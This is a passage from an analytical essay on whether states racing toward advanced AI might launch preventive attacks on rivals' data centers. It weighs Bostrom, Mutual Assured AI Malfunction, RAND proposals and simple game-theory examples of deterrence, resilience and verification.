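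The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, identifies four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well the available kinds of preventive action would work
- how much they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict in which a stronger rival makes extreme demands

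The risk of an attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state to develop it. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI may be better able to attack and to limit the consequences, while a state that is behind would be attacking a rival that may soon be much stronger. The obvious parallel is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, though the United States did not attack to preserve it.

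Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more worried about the state that is behind. They start from the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence because the first state to have it will gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they reply, China and Russia have the same reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. A rival might therefore attack data centers or chip factories, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, in the hope of keeping the war limited. (They call such an attack "preemptive", but in the sense used here it is preventive.)

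On their account, the United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, did not know about its progress, or expected to win the race themselves. Rivals who did not understand would not be racing, so the United States would have no need to race either. Its progress would be hard to hide because a project of this size would leave traces in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. If rivals expected to win, the race would be very close, and the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work. Espionage would either end the American lead or, if it failed, give rivals more reason to use force.

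Katzke and Futerman's argument shows that the case for racing undermines itself, but not that a rival would attack. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive. Their best evidence about how rivals would behave is a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players in a war game do not have to live with the consequences.

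Whether a first strike seems worthwhile can depend on how likely a government thinks it is to be subjugated by a rival. Suppose a government considers subjugation as bad as nuclear war. It thinks an attack on the rival's data centers would cut the risk of subjugation by two-thirds but carry a 10% risk of nuclear war. If it puts the initial risk of subjugation at 30%, attacking lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 30% to 19%. If it puts the initial risk at 5%, attacking raises the total from 5% to 11.5%. At an initial risk of about 14%, the total is the same whether or not it attacks.

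Even a successful attack on data centers could devastate civilization, by Bostrom's definition, only if it started a much larger war. This danger therefore resembles "Castle Bravissimo" more than the altered Cold War, because the attacker risks devastating civilization without intending to cause mass destruction.

### Would an AI lead be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would provide a decisive lead only if it increased military power extremely quickly and also undermined nuclear deterrence. The increase would have to be rapid because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. Because nuclear deterrence must also fail, whether the fear of a rival's AI is justified depends on the same technical questions as whether a disarming strike would work.

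Fearon thinks a nuclear state could resist a much more advanced opponent. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. In Fearon's view, an enormous AI-driven economy would not change that. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

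This is a good argument against conquest, but a state can lose a great deal without being invaded. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asks whether China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it "near-totally disempowered". That could mean the fall of the Communist Party, or only the loss of China's status as a great power. Party leaders might risk nuclear war to keep the Party in power, but it is much less clear that they would do so to keep China a great power.

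Fearon also emphasizes that people must build factories, produce weapons and train forces before new ideas can win a war. Hendrycks and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that superintelligence would speed up this whole process, and they compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The analogy assumes a large gap in usable power, which is the point in dispute, and it leaves out the threat of retaliation, since the Aztecs had no way to destroy Spanish cities.

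### Mistaken fears and the time to act on them

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. The leading AI states, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so bombing a rival's data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

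Rendall and colleagues reply that a state might still risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as they think the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. The Cuban example only partly supports them, because Kennedy accepted a serious risk of war but chose a naval blockade over an air strike. The argument about science fiction is also losing force. They quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although a politician can say that without believing in superintelligence.

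Even if Fearon is right about the technology, states could still go to war. Rendall and colleagues note that unjustified worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. AI makes mistaken beliefs more likely because its power is hard to measure. A government can count a rival's missiles, but it cannot easily tell how capable an unreleased AI system is or whether the rival has already hacked the government's own command network.

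The pace of AI progress affects how long a government has to correct a mistake. Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. If that process became very fast, a rival might have little warning of a jump in capabilities. It would probably have more warning of a disarming strike that relied on thousands of new satellites or interceptors, because the attacker would have to build and launch them first. Cyberweapons don't require such a visible build-up. A longer warning gives the threatened state time to disperse its forces and negotiate, but also to plan a preventive attack.

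## What could remove the incentive

Bostrom considers several ways to make a Type-2a vulnerability less dangerous. One is for the states involved to become more peaceful. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two rivals had a relationship like Finland and Sweden's. Only a few governments would have to change, though Bostrom thinks this would be difficult. The change would also have to last. With the payoffs used earlier for a safe first strike, a 0.2% suspicion that the other side will attack is enough to justify attacking first, and even friendly neighbors might struggle to rule out a risk that small through decades of elections and coups.

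Caution by one state may not help much, because its rival keeps both the weapons and the motive. Domestic surveillance might make disarmament treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom considers it equally plausible that the overall effect would be harmful. He points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda.

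Bostrom's main answer is effective global governance, which he says makes the solution "trivial". A world authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and carry out whatever inspections were needed to stop anyone from rebuilding them. It could also keep an arsenal of its own, because ten hidden warheads, which matter little against a rival with thousands, would otherwise give their owner a monopoly once everyone else had disarmed.

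### Is world government necessary?

Strong global governance solves the problem by definition, because Bostrom defines it as the capacity to ensure cooperation even when states have very strong reasons to refuse. Creating that capacity is hard. In the altered Cold War, each superpower would have to give up its weapons while fearing an attack, and neither could rely on the other's promise to do the same. Real governments failed at an easier version of this task. Bostrom notes that decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, although eliminating most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

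The Cold War also suggests that states can remove much of the incentive without a world government. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani calls a secure second strike the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. In the earlier table, secure retaliation raises the suspicion needed to justify an attack from 0.2% to 95%. Bostrom says that new protective technology can close vulnerabilities. On that view, missile submarines helped close a vulnerability that had existed since the 1950s, while the world remained semi-anarchic.

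Bostrom observes that a country could guarantee retaliation by building enough hardened missile silos, but that so many missiles might also give it a safe first strike against its rival. Submarines and mobile launchers are safer because they can survive by hiding, so a country needs fewer of them. The superpowers also agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses, which made it harder for either to hope to block the other's retaliation.

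None of this refutes Bostrom's scenario, which assumes that a secure second-strike force may be impossible. But the scenario makes world government necessary only if the attacker keeps its advantage whatever the defender invents. If the advantage is temporary, states need to survive the dangerous period, and better defenses may arrive sooner than a world government. Bostrom recommends trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He concedes that this cannot solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage once technology is fully mature.

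Bostrom also allows that a single superpower could stabilize the world if it became dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency. But its rise might provoke a preventive war, because of the commitment problem that Fearon describes. A weaker state would probably do better to accept its decline than to risk retaliation from a rising power with secure nuclear forces, but attacking may be worthwhile if a first strike is safe. A superpower's rise is therefore most likely to cause a war when first strikes are safe, which is the situation Bostrom wants it to stabilize.

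Even a world government that formed peacefully might do more harm than good. Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology or special interest group captured it, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. People might also see it as less legitimate than their own governments. He says little about these drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he leaves open whether stronger governance would be desirable overall.

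The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that anyone who looks for new advantages of governance should also look for new disadvantages. He warns that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely scenarios favor more governance and others favor less, and weighing them may be very hard. He also worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly. Hanson would give priority to improving the quality of governance, so that people can gain its benefits without suffering from its failures.

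The capture of a world government is one of the extreme scenarios that count in favor of less governance. Civilization could recover from many events that meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but it might never escape a global tyranny. If the chance of capture were 0.5% a year, it would reach 39% over a century. That risk might be worth accepting if devastation were otherwise "extremely likely", as the vulnerable world hypothesis requires, but it would be much harder to justify if states merely had some incentive to attack.

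### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The main proposals for AI do not require a world government. The best known is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its purpose is to make a bid for dominance less likely to succeed, and so less attractive. It would work as follows:

1. A state concludes that it could not survive a rival's sole possession of superintelligence, because the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the AI.
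2. It watches for projects that could create such a lead. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research autonomously.
3. If it finds one, it sabotages the project. It might begin by covertly interfering with training, then move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.
4. The rival foresees this and does not make the attempt. Since each side can threaten the other, both hold back.

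In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They hope MAIM can hold off conflict for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement with verification.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from seeking dominance only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose a state values dominance at 100, continued parity at 50 and the aftermath of a sabotaged project at 30. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, a bid for dominance has an expected value of 100 − 70*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is above about 71%.

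Even that may be too optimistic. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND that a state loses about as much by halting its own program as it would if a rival sabotaged it. If both outcomes are worth 50, the bid is worth 100 − 50*q*, so it is better than holding back unless sabotage is certain to succeed. A state must also trust its rival to hold back. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival will achieve dominance and leave it with nothing, restraint is worth only 25. Under the original payoffs, a bid that is certain to fail is worth 30, so it is still better than restraint.

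Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack can be useful even if it does not stop the race. If rivals threaten to attack projects that use the riskiest methods, a developer may choose safer methods. Protecting a project also takes resources that could go to research, and a state that continues despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions.

MAIM requires each side to know what the other is building. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US policymakers with a cheaply developed model. Governments could also see threats that do not exist, for example by taking chips meant for a national cloud service as evidence of a bid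 for superintelligence. Arnold fears that each side might then attack because it expects the other to attack.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and spies recognize 90% of the real bids but mistake 10% of harmless projects for bids. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a circularity in the argument about inspections. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they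 cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

A government with good information would still have to decide when to act. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a rival could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because gradual automation inside a laboratory is much easier to miss than a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Other states could monitor these more easily, but enforcing such a limit would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

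Sabotage might only delay a rival. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced AI projects depend on fragile supply chains and need enormous data centers, which are hard to put underground.

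More destructive sabotage is also more likely to start a war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja propose escalating gradually, so that each side can see how seriously the other takes the matter before the damage becomes severe. The Iranian precedent is weak evidence of whether this would work between nuclear powers, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

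Delaney, who also wrote the IAPS review of this debate, roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. But the same figures imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down, which would make MAIM a very dangerous way to prevent a war.

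### Making it safer to wait

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society more resilient, partly by dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure.

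The promises would lower each side's estimate of *P*, the chance that its rival will attack, though Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. Keeping up in AI would reduce what a state loses by waiting, and dispersed data centers would reduce what its rival gains by striking.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a similar approach for the United States. They would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Falling behind for a time would then be less frightening.

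That could be enough to change a government's decision. In the earlier example, a government facing a 30% risk of subjugation could lower its total risk of catastrophe by attacking its rival's data centers. If resilience first reduced the risk of subjugation to 10%, attacking would raise the total from 10% to 13%. This approach finds support in another RAND paper, in which Jackson (2026) argues that a lasting advantage depends less on how a country develops AI models than on how it deploys them. If so, coming second in the race to build them need not be decisive.

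MAIM and the RAND proposals conflict over whether to protect data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr wants to harden and disperse them. Each view has a Cold War precedent. Protecting missile submarines was stabilizing because it preserved the ability to retaliate, but a shield over cities could have made a first strike safer for the attacker. Protecting a data center that helps defend a country is more like protecting the submarines, while protecting one that is about to produce a decisive weapon is more like building the shield, because it removes the rival's last chance to intervene.

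The choice therefore depends partly on how quickly an AI lead could become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would bring total defeat and resilience would have time to work. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a state might strengthen its power grid during the crucial months and still lose.

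### When both sides share the danger

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse of AI, loss of control and proliferation.

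A simple example, with payoffs that are not Root's, shows how this can happen. Each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Now suppose that each side that sabotages also creates a danger that lowers both sides' payoffs by 1.5. Against a rival that cooperates, a side now gets 2.5 from sabotaging and 3 from cooperating. Against a rival that sabotages, it gets −2 from sabotaging and −1.5 from cooperating. Cooperation is now better in both cases.

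This works because a second uncooperative state makes the danger worse. If one is enough to create the whole danger, the 1.5 is lost as soon as either side refuses to cooperate. Against a rival that sabotages, cooperating is still worth −1.5, but sabotaging is now worth −0.5. Each side then cooperates only if it trusts the other to do so. So a warning that superintelligence could escape everyone's control may not stop a race, because a government might accept the warning and still reason that its rival will create the danger anyway.

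In a safe first strike, most of the harm falls on the victim, so shared danger does less to encourage restraint. Nuclear winter could change that if leaders believed in it. If they expected it to lower the attacker's payoff in the earlier table from 0.9 to −50, with the other payoffs unchanged, the suspicion needed to justify an attack would rise from 0.2% to about 50%. Better evidence about the consequences of an attack could therefore remove much of the incentive without changing the weapons, if the evidence was true and both governments accepted it.

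### Inspections and agreements

An agreement to slow down or share control of AI would need verification, since otherwise each side might break it for fear that the other already had. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where AI hardware is located and using AI to help inspect data centers. But inspectors would have to work out what the computers were doing. Unlike a nuclear missile, which has an obvious military purpose, the same AI model can write software for a bank or an army. Some contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is poorly suited to this kind of race for AGI, and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

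Verifying a state's present behavior would not show what it will do once it is dominant. Delaney's IAPS review mentions an unusual way to address this commitment problem. The United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a replacement without that restriction. Its promise would then no longer depend only on the goodwill of future leaders. But China would need to verify the training, and Delaney doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself so tightly.

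Governments have taken at least one small step towards restraint. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses the danger of an AI launching an attack by itself, but it does not limit AI that could help humans plan a disarming strike, and it included no inspections. American export controls on advanced chips restrict a rival's AI, but they are unilateral and give China no assurance about American intentions.

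Bostrom notes that a more ambitious agreement can take decades, because states must explain why they need it, negotiate terms, overcome domestic opposition and build the institutions to enforce it. But the time between recognizing a dangerous technology and needing protection from it could be very short. The protection might even have to be in place before governments accept that the danger is real.
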